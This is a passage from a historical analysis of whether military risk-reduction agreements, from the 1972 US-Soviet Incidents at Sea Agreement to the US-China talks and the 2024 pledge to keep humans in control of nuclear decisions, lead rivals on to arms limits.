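The two agreements could still have helped SALT I, which followed eight months later, most likely by raising morale. They showed that Smith and Semenov's teams could finish an agreement and that their governments would sign it. But the outline of the missile deal was already four months old when they were signed, and the remaining disputes were over radars, submarines and the size of missile silos, which the accidents agreement did nothing to resolve.

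### Did the naval talks touch the missile talks?

The naval and missile negotiators had few chances to meet. The first naval round took place in Moscow between the fifth round of SALT, which ended in Helsinki on 24 September 1971, and the sixth, which began in Vienna on 15 November. In May 1972 Warner and Kasatonov's delegations were in Washington while Smith and Semenov were in Helsinki. There is no sign of a joint session or a shared text, and the subjects hardly overlapped, since the missile talks covered submarine missiles and the naval talks excluded submerged submarines.

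The two negotiations were connected at higher levels of government. In *Book Reviews*, a review of the naval historian David Winkler's book on the agreement, McKinney (2019) mentions laborious preparations between departments in Washington before the naval talks. The White House followed both negotiations, which shared the summit deadline, and McKinney writes that news of Nixon's visit gave the naval talks urgency and legitimacy. The summit probably explains why Moscow gave way on fixed distances in May 1972 after holding out the previous October, though Soviet records might show another reason. If so, the political effort that produced SALT I also helped to complete the naval agreement.

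Nixon and Brezhnev were still bargaining over missile silos and submarine launchers on the day Warner and Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The signing could have improved the mood for the last hours of talks. But the two sides signed nearly a dozen agreements at that summit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute commentary, and any of them could have had the same effect.

The dispute over distances also provides the small, local obstacle needed for a fair test of 1972. If Kasatonov had refused to give way and the naval talks had run on into the summer, Nixon would have lost one of the summit's lesser agreements. He and Brezhnev would almost certainly still have signed the missile agreements on 26 May, because their reasons to sign would have remained and no clause in those agreements depended on the naval one.

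### What happened to the number of incidents

Most writers agree that incidents fell after 1972. According to McKinney, Winkler shows that their number and severity "declined dramatically". Pedrozo (2012) credits the agreement with nearly eliminating unsafe flying and ship handling between the two forces for forty years. Navy Secretary Lehman said in 1985 that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s".

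These are comparisons rather than yearly counts, and they come from the American side. McKinney points out that Winkler spoke or wrote to nearly every important American participant but used almost no Russian sources, so Soviet complaints about American ships are mostly missing. Lynn-Jones also found in a 1985 study that behaviour had improved, but much of the naval record was still secret then. Incident counts also depend on captains filing reports. A later U.S. Navy message warned the fleet that it was underreporting incidents with Russian forces, which left American delegates with an incomplete picture at the annual consultations.

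The agreement's apparent effect also depends on the starting year. Redden and Saunders report a marked fall in dangerous encounters from late 1968 through 1969, before the two sides had agreed to talk, and attribute it partly to American statements of concern. The numbers rose again with the 1970 exercise. Measured from that peak, encounters fell after 1972, but some of that fall might have happened without the agreement. The American fleet shrank quickly as the Vietnam War ended, so there were fewer American ships to meet. Soviet captains also gained experience on distant seas, and relations between the governments were better until the middle of the decade.

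Other evidence favours the agreement. The Soviet navy spent more time far from home in the early 1970s than in the 1960s, so ships had more chances to collide, and a fall in the total would mean a larger fall per encounter. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and neither navy fired on the other. Each navy also changed some habits after the other complained. At a news conference in 1983, quoted by the Naval Historical Foundation, Lehman said that when a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". In return, the Americans changed the way their pilots closed in on Soviet bombers. Lehman had reason to praise his own navy's arrangement, but he was also a hard critic of Moscow, and he was describing concessions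 on both sides. The agreement probably made the sea safer, although nobody has shown by how much.

### The agreement in bad years

The dispute over the USS *Harlan County* in April 1980 shows some of the pressure the agreement had to withstand. The US Navy counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April, and two more on 20 and 26 April. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Pentagon officials had already considered postponing the annual review or moving it from Moscow to a neutral city such as Vienna. On 29 April, two weeks before the review was due to open, Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley asked them to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward, the head of the navy, wanted one.

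They did not approve the postponement. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued that it would let Moscow claim a breach of the agreement and demand a new negotiation. He also pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations like these. The American delegation went to Moscow and raised the *Harlan County* complaints. It declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital, which annoyed the Soviet hosts. They kept reminding their guests that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

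The reviews continued in this plainer style under Reagan. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 the visitors saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks remained cordial through 1983, when the missile negotiations in Geneva broke down. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger restricted the delegates' travel but did not stop the meetings.

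The agreement applied only on and over the high seas, not in territorial waters. In February 1988 the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to cross such waters peacefully. Soviet warships rammed both of them. At that summer's review, a Soviet admiral called such voyages needlessly provocative. Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and afterwards recommended that the United States back off. The two governments settled the dispute at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989. McKinney describes an implicit exchange in which Moscow recognised the right of passage and Washington stopped demonstrating it so aggressively.

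The Jackson Hole agreement is the clearest case of the Incidents at Sea Agreement contributing to a later one. The annual review let a Soviet admiral make his case to an American admiral who could take it back to his government. But the Jackson Hole agreement settled the meaning of a rule of international law, and neither side gave up any weapons.

The contacts outlasted the Cold War, although the U.S. Naval Institute commentary notes breaks of several years between meetings. Copp (2016) reports that the two navies held their annual meeting in 2016, even though they had stopped communicating regularly after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) records another meeting in Washington on 18 July 2019. Fifteen days later, the United States formally left the INF Treaty. Talks about ships could evidently continue while a major arms control treaty collapsed,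 as we would expect if the separate-purposes objection is right.

### Limits on the navies themselves

The 1972 agreement's intended next step was for the committee under Article X to consider fixed distances between ships. Such a rule would have been stricter than anything in the agreement, though still not a limit on weapons. Both navies kept meeting, but they did not agree on even this modest tightening of the rules. The U.S. Naval Institute commentary, written 45 years after the signing, describes the dispute as still open and quotes a former Russian admiral who complained in 2016 that the agreement set no distances.

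Missile negotiators and heads of state worked out the limits on the naval weapons each side could deploy, separately from the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The Interim Agreement allowed the United States up to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62, but each had to retire older launchers to go above 656 and 740 respectively. Under the terms in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I Text* (1972), a modern submarine missile counts towards the total whatever type of submarine carries it. Later agreements on strategic arms also counted submarine missiles.

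The two governments once tried to negotiate the size of their fleets in a region. Brezhnev said in June 1971, before the naval talks began, that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on navies that operated far from home. Between June 1977 and February 1978, American and Soviet delegations held four rounds of talks on limiting their forces in the Indian Ocean. The Carter administration suspended the talks as the Soviet Union increased its naval presence during the war between Ethiopia and Somalia. By then the navies had five years of experience with the 1972 rules. Gorbachev revived the idea at Murmansk in October 1987 by proposing limits on naval activity in northern waters, which the US Navy again opposed.

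American reluctance also had practical causes, besides the strategic ones Gray described. The United States would never confirm or deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, and inspections would have broken that policy. Nuclear-armed cruise missiles made the problem worse, because they looked like conventional ones and many kinds of ship could launch them. In July 1989 American scientists, working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, took a radiation detector aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and found a warhead inside its launch tube. The demonstration did not persuade Washington to accept inspections at sea. The START I treaty itself did not limit sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles, but each side separately declared that it would deploy no more than 880 long-range ones.

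The largest cut in naval nuclear weapons came from reciprocal announcements rather than negotiation. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and Gorbachev replied with similar steps eight days later. This looks more like Osgood's scheme, in which one side announces a step and the other reciprocates, than like a series of agreements, each leading to the next. The immediate cause was the failed coup in Moscow that August, which raised fears about who controlled Soviet warheads. Two decades of naval contact may have made it easier for the US Navy to give up the weapons, but many of its officers had already come to see them as a burden.

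### The agreement of 1989

The evidence for the stepping-stone claim is stronger if the next step can be another risk-reduction agreement. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a forum like the naval reviews to prevent dangerous confrontations on land and in territorial waters. According to the U.S. Navy's instruction, a joint military working group met six times between October 1988 and May 1989 and drafted an agreement modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Crowe and General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, signed it in Moscow on 12 June 1989.

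The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities covers four kinds of peacetime conduct: accidental entry into the other country's territory, dangerous use of lasers, dangerous interference with forces in an area that both sides have marked for special caution, and interference with the other side's command networks. A soldier who strays across a border has to try to make contact, and the other side must then tell him what to do, look after him and help him leave. If one side's personnel learn that they are jamming the other's command networks, they have to stop promptly.

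The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1989) carries over procedures from the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under both, officers report incidents through attachés and a joint commission meets every year. Under an annex to the 1989 agreement, ships communicate with the special signals that the two navies had developed under the 1972 one. By contrast, no wording, procedure or channel from the naval talks appears in the SALT I missile agreements. The timing of the 1989 agreement still owes much to Gorbachev, under whom Soviet and American generals met far more often than before.

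Other governments borrowed the naval rules too. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed agreements with Moscow on incidents at sea. Britain signed its agreement in 1986. Raynova finds mostly minor differences in wording, although most of the later agreements added bans on dangerous lasers and on firing signal rockets at the other side. Some proposals would extend the model to China or to AI.

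### Evidence that could change the verdict

Soviet papers could show that experience from the naval talks mattered more than it appears to have. Kasatonov's instructions for October 1971 and May 1972 would show why Moscow dropped its demand for fixed distances, and whether anyone told him to settle for the sake of the missile agreements. If the Soviet leadership took the naval talks as a sign that Washington would bargain fairly over missiles, there should be evidence of this in its preparations for the summit. A list of the officials in Kissinger's office and the two foreign ministries who worked on both subjects would help identify anyone who could have carried ideas from one set of talks to the other.

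The most useful records for the later years would be the reports that Soviet admirals wrote after the annual reviews. If the Soviet navy had come to trust the US Navy, it might have advised Gorbachev to accept deeper cuts in submarine missiles or to match Bush's withdrawals in 1991. To measure the effect on safety, historians would need both navies' incident reports for the same years, classified by the same definition of an incident and compared with the number of days their ships spent close together.

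## Other rivals: Europe, South Asia, Korea, and the United States and China at sea

Soviet archives may one day show how much the hotline and the naval rules mattered to Moscow, but they would settle the question for only one pair of governments, and the stepping-stone claim is about rivals in general. Testing it on other rivals requires deciding beforehand what counts as a success, because most rivals eventually sign something, and under a loose rule almost any pair would count.

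In the table below, an agreement scores a yes if its signatories signed a limit on the number, type, testing or deployment of their own nuclear or conventional forces within the next ten years. A signed limit counts even if it later collapsed, but a promise to set limits later does not. The ten-year window is arbitrary, but without a time limit no agreement could ever be scored a no.

| Rivals | Risk-reduction agreement | Limit within ten years? | What followed |
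|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union | Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
| United States, Soviet Union | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Yes | SALT I, 1972 |
| NATO and Warsaw Pact states | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | No | Talks on force cuts stalled |
| NATO and Warsaw Pact states | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Yes | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 |
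| Argentina, Brazil | Joint nuclear policy group, 1985 | Yes | Ban on nuclear explosives, 1991 |
| China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | Border agreement, 1996 | Yes | Troop ceilings near the border, 1997 |
| China, India | Border agreements, 1993 and 1996 | No | Promised ceilings never set |
| India, Pakistan | Military hotline, 1971 | No | |
| India, Pakistan | Agreement not to attack nuclear sites, 1988 | No | Nuclear tests, 1998 |
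| India, Pakistan | Notice of exercises and airspace rules, 1991 | No | Nuclear tests, 1998; Kargil war, 1999 |
| India, Pakistan | Lahore memorandum, 1999 | No | Kargil war, 1999 |
| North and South Korea | Hotline, 1971 | No | |
| North and South Korea | Basic Agreement, 1991 | On paper | Declaration against nuclear weapons, 1992 |
| North and South Korea | Military agreement, 2018 | Contains limits itself | Collapsed, 2023–24 |
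| United States, China | Maritime consultations and leaders' hotline, 1998 | No | |
| United States, China | Defence telephone link, 2008 | No | |
| United States, China | Two memoranda on notice and conduct, 2014 | No | |

Five of the seventeen agreements score a yes, ten score a no, and two Korean ones fit neither answer. These totals depend heavily on what one counts. Listing every US–Soviet agreement from 1971 onwards would add more yeses, because the two governments signed a weapons treaty within ten years of each. Counting rivalries instead of agreements gives four successes out of eight. Rivals that fail to agree on arms limits often keep signing hotline and notification agreements, so they appear more often in the list.

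The rule is also generous. It credits the Incidents at Sea Agreement with SALT I, which the two leaders signed a day later.

### Europe

The Helsinki Final Act asked states to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting foreign observers was optional, and the Act did not provide for inspections. According to Darilek, neither superpower really welcomed these measures. Neutral and non-aligned governments pushed for them because the two alliances had shut them out of separate talks in Vienna on cutting forces in Central Europe.

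The Vienna talks had opened in 1973, nearly two years before the Helsinki agreement, and they ended in February 1989 without a treaty. One obstacle was that the alliances could not agree on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had. Western estimates exceeded the Eastern figures by about 150,000, and advance notice of exercises did not help close that gap. The Helsinki measures also did little to restrain Moscow, which staged large exercises near Poland's borders in 1981 to intimidate the reformers there.

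Stockholm was a much stricter agreement. It doubled the notice period to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and let any participant demand an inspection that the host could not refuse, though no country had to accept more than three a year. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. Negotiations on conventional forces opened in March 1989 and within twenty months produced a treaty that limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks. The treaty's inspections went far beyond Stockholm's, but Soviet commanders had already received foreign inspectors.

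Darilek writes that the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements "helped to pave the way" for the force cuts, but also that there is "no clear, direct connection" between them and the 1990 treaty. He thinks the cuts owed far more to the political revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, which the earlier agreements had little to do with. The dates support him, since Gorbachev announced in December 1988, three months before the new talks opened, that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops on its own. Darilek does maintain that force cuts could hardly have come first, because governments were reaching agreements on conduct while the talks on cuts were stuck. Conduct was therefore the easier subject, but it does not follow that progress on it helped with the cuts.

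Rules of conduct are an easy first step as long as they are mild. During the 1989–90 negotiations, NATO proposed limiting exercises of more than 40,000 troops to one every two years and capping the number of tanks an army could take out of storage at a time. The negotiators dropped these rules from the treaty, partly for lack of time. Darilek concludes that officials would rather give up some forces than accept limits on how they used the rest.

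### China's land borders

China and the Soviet Union fought over an island in the Ussuri River in 1969 and kept very large armies along their border for the next twenty years. In April 1996, in Shanghai, China agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to give notice of military exercises near the border, invite observers and limit the size of the exercises. A year later, in Moscow, the same five states agreed to cap troops and heavy weapons within 100 kilometres of the border. China could keep 130,400 soldiers in its zone, and the other four together could keep the same number in theirs.

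This case comes closest to fitting the stepping-stone claim, because the same governments signed an agreement on conduct first and one on numbers second. But Chinese and Soviet officials had already agreed in April 1990 on principles for both cutting forces and building confidence. They negotiated both subjects at once and finished the easier one first. Beijing and Moscow had also settled most of their border by treaty in 1991, and the Russian army in the Far East was shrinking anyway because it lacked money.

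China made similar promises to India in the same year. In November 1996 the two governments agreed to notify each other of large exercises near the line that separates their forces in the Himalayas, and not to open fire within two kilometres of it. They also promised to limit troops, tanks, heavy guns and missiles there to ceilings they would set later, but they never set them. One reason is that they have not agreed where the line runs, so neither can say which of the other's soldiers are near it.

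In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones but did not shoot, and at least twenty Indians and four Chinese died. The ban on firing, which the two governments had signed 24 years earlier, probably kept the brawl from becoming a battle, but no limit on forces had followed it.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan stand out among rivals for having signed many of these agreements and achieved little arms control. Their armies opened a hotline between their directors of military operations after the 1971 war. On 31 December 1988 the two governments promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites every January. In April 1991 they agreed to give notice of large exercises and to keep combat aircraft at least ten kilometres from the border.

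These agreements came out of scares. A huge Indian exercise near the border in the winter of 1986–87 put both armies on alert, and a crisis over Kashmir followed in 1990. In May 1998 both countries tested nuclear weapons. In February 1999 their prime ministers met in Lahore, where the two foreign secretaries signed a memorandum that promised notice of missile tests and steps to prevent accidental nuclear use. It also restated each side's own moratorium on nuclear tests, with an escape clause. This is the closest the two have come to an agreed nuclear limit. Pakistani troops were already crossing the line of control at Kargil, in Kashmir, when the prime ministers met, and by May the two countries were at war there.

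The coding rule leaves out chemical weapons. A strict reader who included them could still count this case as a yes, because India and Pakistan jointly declared in August 1992 that they would never develop, produce, acquire or use them. But the declaration would be weak support for the claim, since India disclosed five years later that it had a stockpile.

The reasons limits did not follow are fairly clear. Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's larger army. India must also deter China, so a ceiling suited to its rivalry with Pakistan would leave it with too few weapons against China. The two countries also still dispute Kashmir. The military hotline has been useful nonetheless. On 10 May 2025, after four days of missile and drone strikes, the Pakistani director of military operations used it to call his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop fighting.

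### The two Koreas

North and South Korea opened their first direct telephone line in September 1971, through their Red Cross societies, and added one between the two governments in 1972. No limit on either army followed in the next ten years. North Korea has cut the lines when displeased, and it stopped answering calls in April 2023.

In December 1991 North and South Korea signed a Basic Agreement that provided for a military hotline, notice of exercises and talks on reducing arms. In January 1992 they signed a joint declaration not to test, make, receive or possess nuclear weapons. Strictly applied, the coding rule counts this as a yes after about five weeks. But the negotiators had worked on the two texts as a package, so the first is very unlikely to have led to the second, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 despite the declaration.

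The inter-Korean military agreement of 19 September 2018 needs its own coding because it contains both the proposed cause, risk reduction, and the proposed effect, arms control. It reduced risk by creating no-fly zones and stopping artillery drills near the border. It also required each side to withdraw eleven guard posts from the demilitarised zone and to disarm the soldiers at Panmunjom. These measures limit where forces may be, so they count as arms control under the definition used here. After a North Korean satellite launch in November 2023, Seoul suspended part of the agreement and Pyongyang renounced all of it. Seoul suspended the rest in June 2024. The ten-year window runs until September 2028.

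### Why the table cannot prove cause

Eight rivalries are far too few to show whether risk-reduction agreements lead to limits. If limits followed in 30 per cent of rivalries without such an agreement and 50 per cent of those with one, the effect would be large. Even so, a four-in-five chance of detecting it, with the usual one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm, would require about 90 rivalries of each kind, far more than exist.

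The table also leaves out rivals who signed no risk-reduction agreement, so it can't show whether four in eight is a high or low rate. Some of those rivals did agree to limits. Britain and the United States restricted their warships on the Great Lakes in 1817, soon after the War of 1812. Iranian commanders dismissed an American idea for a naval hotline in the Persian Gulf in 2011, and four years later Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment. Many other hostile pairs have had neither a hotline nor a limit, and there is no agreed list of them.

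The states in the table also chose to sign. If governments sign hotline agreements when they already want a settlement, the agreements will look more effective than they are. Selection can also make them look less effective, as with India and Pakistan, which signed after frightening crises. Rivals in that position are less likely than most to agree on arms limits whatever else they sign, so their failure to do so is weak evidence against hotlines.

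The state of the main territorial dispute separates the rivalries where limits followed from the others better than the agreements do. Where limits followed, that dispute had been settled or was easing: Berlin and the division of Germany, a quarrel between Argentina and Brazil over dams on the Paraná River, and most of the Sino-Soviet border. The disputes over Kashmir, the Himalayan line, Taiwan and the division of Korea all remain open. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because it was drawn from the same cases it explains. It does fit Krepon's view that the more demanding measures have to wait for a settlement.

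### The United States and China: agreements and unanswered calls

On 19 January 1998 the US Secretary of Defense, William Cohen, and the Chinese defence minister, Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing. The preamble, which FAS reproduces in *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America*, refers to promoting "common understanding" about what each side's ships and aircraft do. The agreement provides for annual meetings but, unlike the 1972 agreement, has no rules on mock attacks, signals or manoeuvres. Ross, in a paper for a Japanese institute, finds it "significantly different" from the US–Soviet model in design and function.

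Redden and Saunders report that the Americans came to the meetings to work out procedures for captains and pilots, while the Chinese came to discuss wider political and military questions. Pedrozo (2012), a retired US Navy lawyer who took part in the negotiations, writes in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that Chinese delegates used the meetings to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan and American surveillance. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, whose officers attend, says the talks are "not designed to resolve areas of disagreement".

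A hotline between the two presidents followed in the spring of 1998. That June, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that they would stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other. The pledge fell short of arms control because either side could have reversed it in minutes and neither could check the other's compliance. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington said it was a mistake. Clinton tried to telephone Jiang, who did not take a call for about a week.

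On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed their damaged plane at a Chinese airfield. American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in authority by telephone. Chinese officers probably could not speak until the Communist Party's leaders had decided what to say, and a hotline could not have changed that. China held the crew for eleven days, until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The consultation agreement was more useful afterwards, when the two sides discussed the collision at a special meeting in Guam in September and again in Beijing in December.

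The United States and China opened a defence telephone link in 2008. In 2014 they signed a memorandum on notice of major military activities and another on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, and in 2015 they added annexes on aircraft and on the use of the telephone link in a crisis. Also in 2014, the navies of the western Pacific, including the American and Chinese navies, adopted a code for unplanned encounters that listed coloured flares and standard English phrases. A Chinese vice admiral, Xu Hongmeng, stressed at the time that the code was voluntary, according to gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*.

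The 2008 link failed its best-known test in February 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had drifted across the United States, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment worked, but China had decided to show anger by refusing to talk.

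The United States and China did not agree to an arms limit within ten years of their 1998, 2008 or 2014 agreements. Independent estimates put China's arsenal at about 250 warheads in 2014, and Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 now, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

### Why Beijing distrusts such measures

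Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls fishing and mining in an exclusive economic zone that extends up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. The United States holds that foreign navies may gather intelligence there freely, and China holds that it may stop them. Most of the dangerous encounters between the two countries have taken place in or near China's zone.

Redden and Saunders argue that China understands the safety rules and sometimes breaks them on purpose. They compare its close passes to what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance." The pilot or captain creates some risk of an accident so that the other side will stay away. A rule that makes such encounters safe removes that pressure and lets American surveillance continue. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about the safety of its people but cared about national security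 more. The Soviet navy had its own spy ships off the American coast, so it stood to gain as much protection from safety rules as it gave.

Susan Thornton, who ran the State Department's East Asia bureau until 2018, adds other reasons in an essay for the Stimson Center. Washington and Moscow made their agreements during a thaw, when they had roughly equal arsenals and their forces met all over the world. China has a much smaller arsenal and meets American forces mainly near its own coast. It also relies on uncertainty to deter, above all over Taiwan. Beijing fears that American leaders would act more boldly if they knew exactly how China would respond to each move.

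China objects even more strongly to limits on weapons. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) cites scholars who find that Beijing sees American proposals for bilateral arms control as a way to weaken China's deterrent. Yet China belongs to more than a dozen multilateral arms control and disarmament agreements, and the 1997 border ceilings show that it will accept numerical limits when they bind both sides equally.

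Military contact between the United States and China has become a bargaining tool. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014) describes military ties that grew close in 1997–98 and again in 2000, but suffered from the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the Belgrade bombing and the 2001 collision. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several military dialogues and talks on climate, as Kimmel notes. Washington has broken off contacts too, notably after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. A channel that one side closes in protest will tend to be shut when it is most needed. The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept the annual naval reviews going through the war in Afghanistan and the collapse of the missile talks in 1983.

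### Pedrozo's case against an incidents-at-sea agreement, and the replies

Several American officers and scholars have wanted to copy the 1972 agreement outright. Admiral Timothy Keating told senators in 2007 that the United States should negotiate one with China, and Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral, called for the same in 2009. Their best argument was the US–Soviet record. McVadon's figures, which Pedrozo accepts, show incidents falling from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the signing.

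Pedrozo still gave six reasons to refuse an agreement. He argued that the Chinese navy was not a global force and did not deserve the status an agreement would give it. The two countries read the law of the sea in opposite ways. Chinese harassment came mostly from civilian ships, which a naval agreement would not cover. An agreement on the Cold War model would mark the relationship as hostile. He added that China had broken earlier promises to its neighbours and that the existing rules were good enough.

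The argument about standing has weakened most. In 2012 Pedrozo counted eleven American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones. China now has three carriers, and more warships than the United States. Standing may also be a reason to offer an agreement. Redden and Saunders report that the Soviet navy valued the prestige of dealing with the US Navy as an equal. A navy that enjoys that status could lose it by behaving badly.

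His point about civilian ships is much stronger. In March 2009, a Chinese naval intelligence ship and two government patrol vessels stood by while two cargo ships tried to snag the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable*'s towed cable, then stopped in the American ship's path. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have bound the cargo ships. Beijing put its coast guard under military command in 2018, so a new agreement could cover it, but fishing boats and merchant ships acting on official instructions would still be left out.

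On the law, Pedrozo reasonably feared that Beijing would use the negotiations to demand a minimum distance for American ships and aircraft, as Moscow had done in 1971, and that Washington would be less firm this time. But American and Soviet officers worked under the 1972 rules for seventeen years while their governments disagreed about the passage of warships through territorial waters, so an agreement can work without a shared reading of the law. Pedrozo also allows that China may change its view of the law as its navy operates farther from home, and Chinese spy ships have since watched exercises off Hawaii.

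His charge of bad faith rests on cases such as China's failure to notify Japan of research voyages after promising in 2001 to do so. The same charge would count against the rules he prefers, because China has signed those too. Soviet captains also broke the 1972 agreement, and the Americans could complain at the annual review.

Redden and Saunders agreed with Pedrozo that existing rules were enough at sea, but noted that no codified rules covered encounters between military aircraft. The 2014 memorandum on encounters and its 2015 annex filled that gap, and gave the two countries something close to the agreement Pedrozo had opposed. The results partly support his view. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. After Biden and Xi met that November, American officials reported a sharp fall,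 although the text of the rules had not changed. Chinese pilots' behavior followed the state of relations between the two governments, as the common-cause explanation would predict.

### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Relations improved again in late 2025. The US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, said after meeting the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, that they had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate", according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. On 26 September 2026 China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would speed up a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, UA.News reported in *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Later that month officers from both sides met in Shanghai for the annual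 talks under the 1998 agreement and reviewed how each had followed the 2014 rules, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

The old quarrel continues. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026) reports that after the May session of the same talks, in Hawaii, the Chinese military issued a statement in which it praised communication between the two forces but denounced "close-in reconnaissance".

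Kühn and Williams would build on agreements of this kind. They propose "behavioral arms control", meaning informal commitments about what armed forces do rather than how many weapons they have. They hope it can serve as a bridge until formal limits become possible again. This is a version of the stepping-stone claim, but Washington and Beijing have had conduct agreements since 2014 and are no nearer a formal limit. Kühn and Williams's best evidence was that Chinese officials had begun to discuss nuclear arms control with American officials in November 2023. Beijing suspended those talks in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

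Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, nine months after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they pledged dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and no plans for arms control talks. Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism among the three powers, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, but China still insisted that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts before it accepts any limit on its own weapons.

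## US–China agreements on AI and nuclear command, 2023–2026

It is too early to tell whether the human-control statement of 16 November 2024, a risk-reduction agreement, supports the stepping-stone claim. The AI dialogue and the AI incident channel followed within two years, but Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any limit on weapons or AI systems. Under the ten-year rule used for the other rivals, they have until November 2034 to do so. A looser version of the claim, that the statement made the later AI agreements more likely, can already be tested.

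### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House reported that they wanted to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the governments, which the Chinese account also listed among the results. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI. The idea of a channel therefore predates the human-control statement by a year.

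American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry led China's. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Sullivan thinks Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". Officials had described Geneva as the first of several meetings, but no more took place, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026).

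The nuclear commitment seems to have been negotiated separately from the Geneva talks. Sullivan has said that it took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun by the Woodside summit, six months before Geneva. The Geneva delegations probably did not discuss nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Sullivan most likely negotiated the commitment in his meetings with Wang, but neither government has published a record of the negotiations.

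When Biden and Xi met in Lima, the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two leaders also stressed that military AI should be developed "in a prudent and responsible manner". An official Chinese summary echoed the nuclear commitment. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) notes that China had never made this commitment before. Sullivan called it an important first step.

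The commitment required little of Washington because the Biden administration had already promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That promise also covers the information that reaches the president, which the Lima sentence does not mention.

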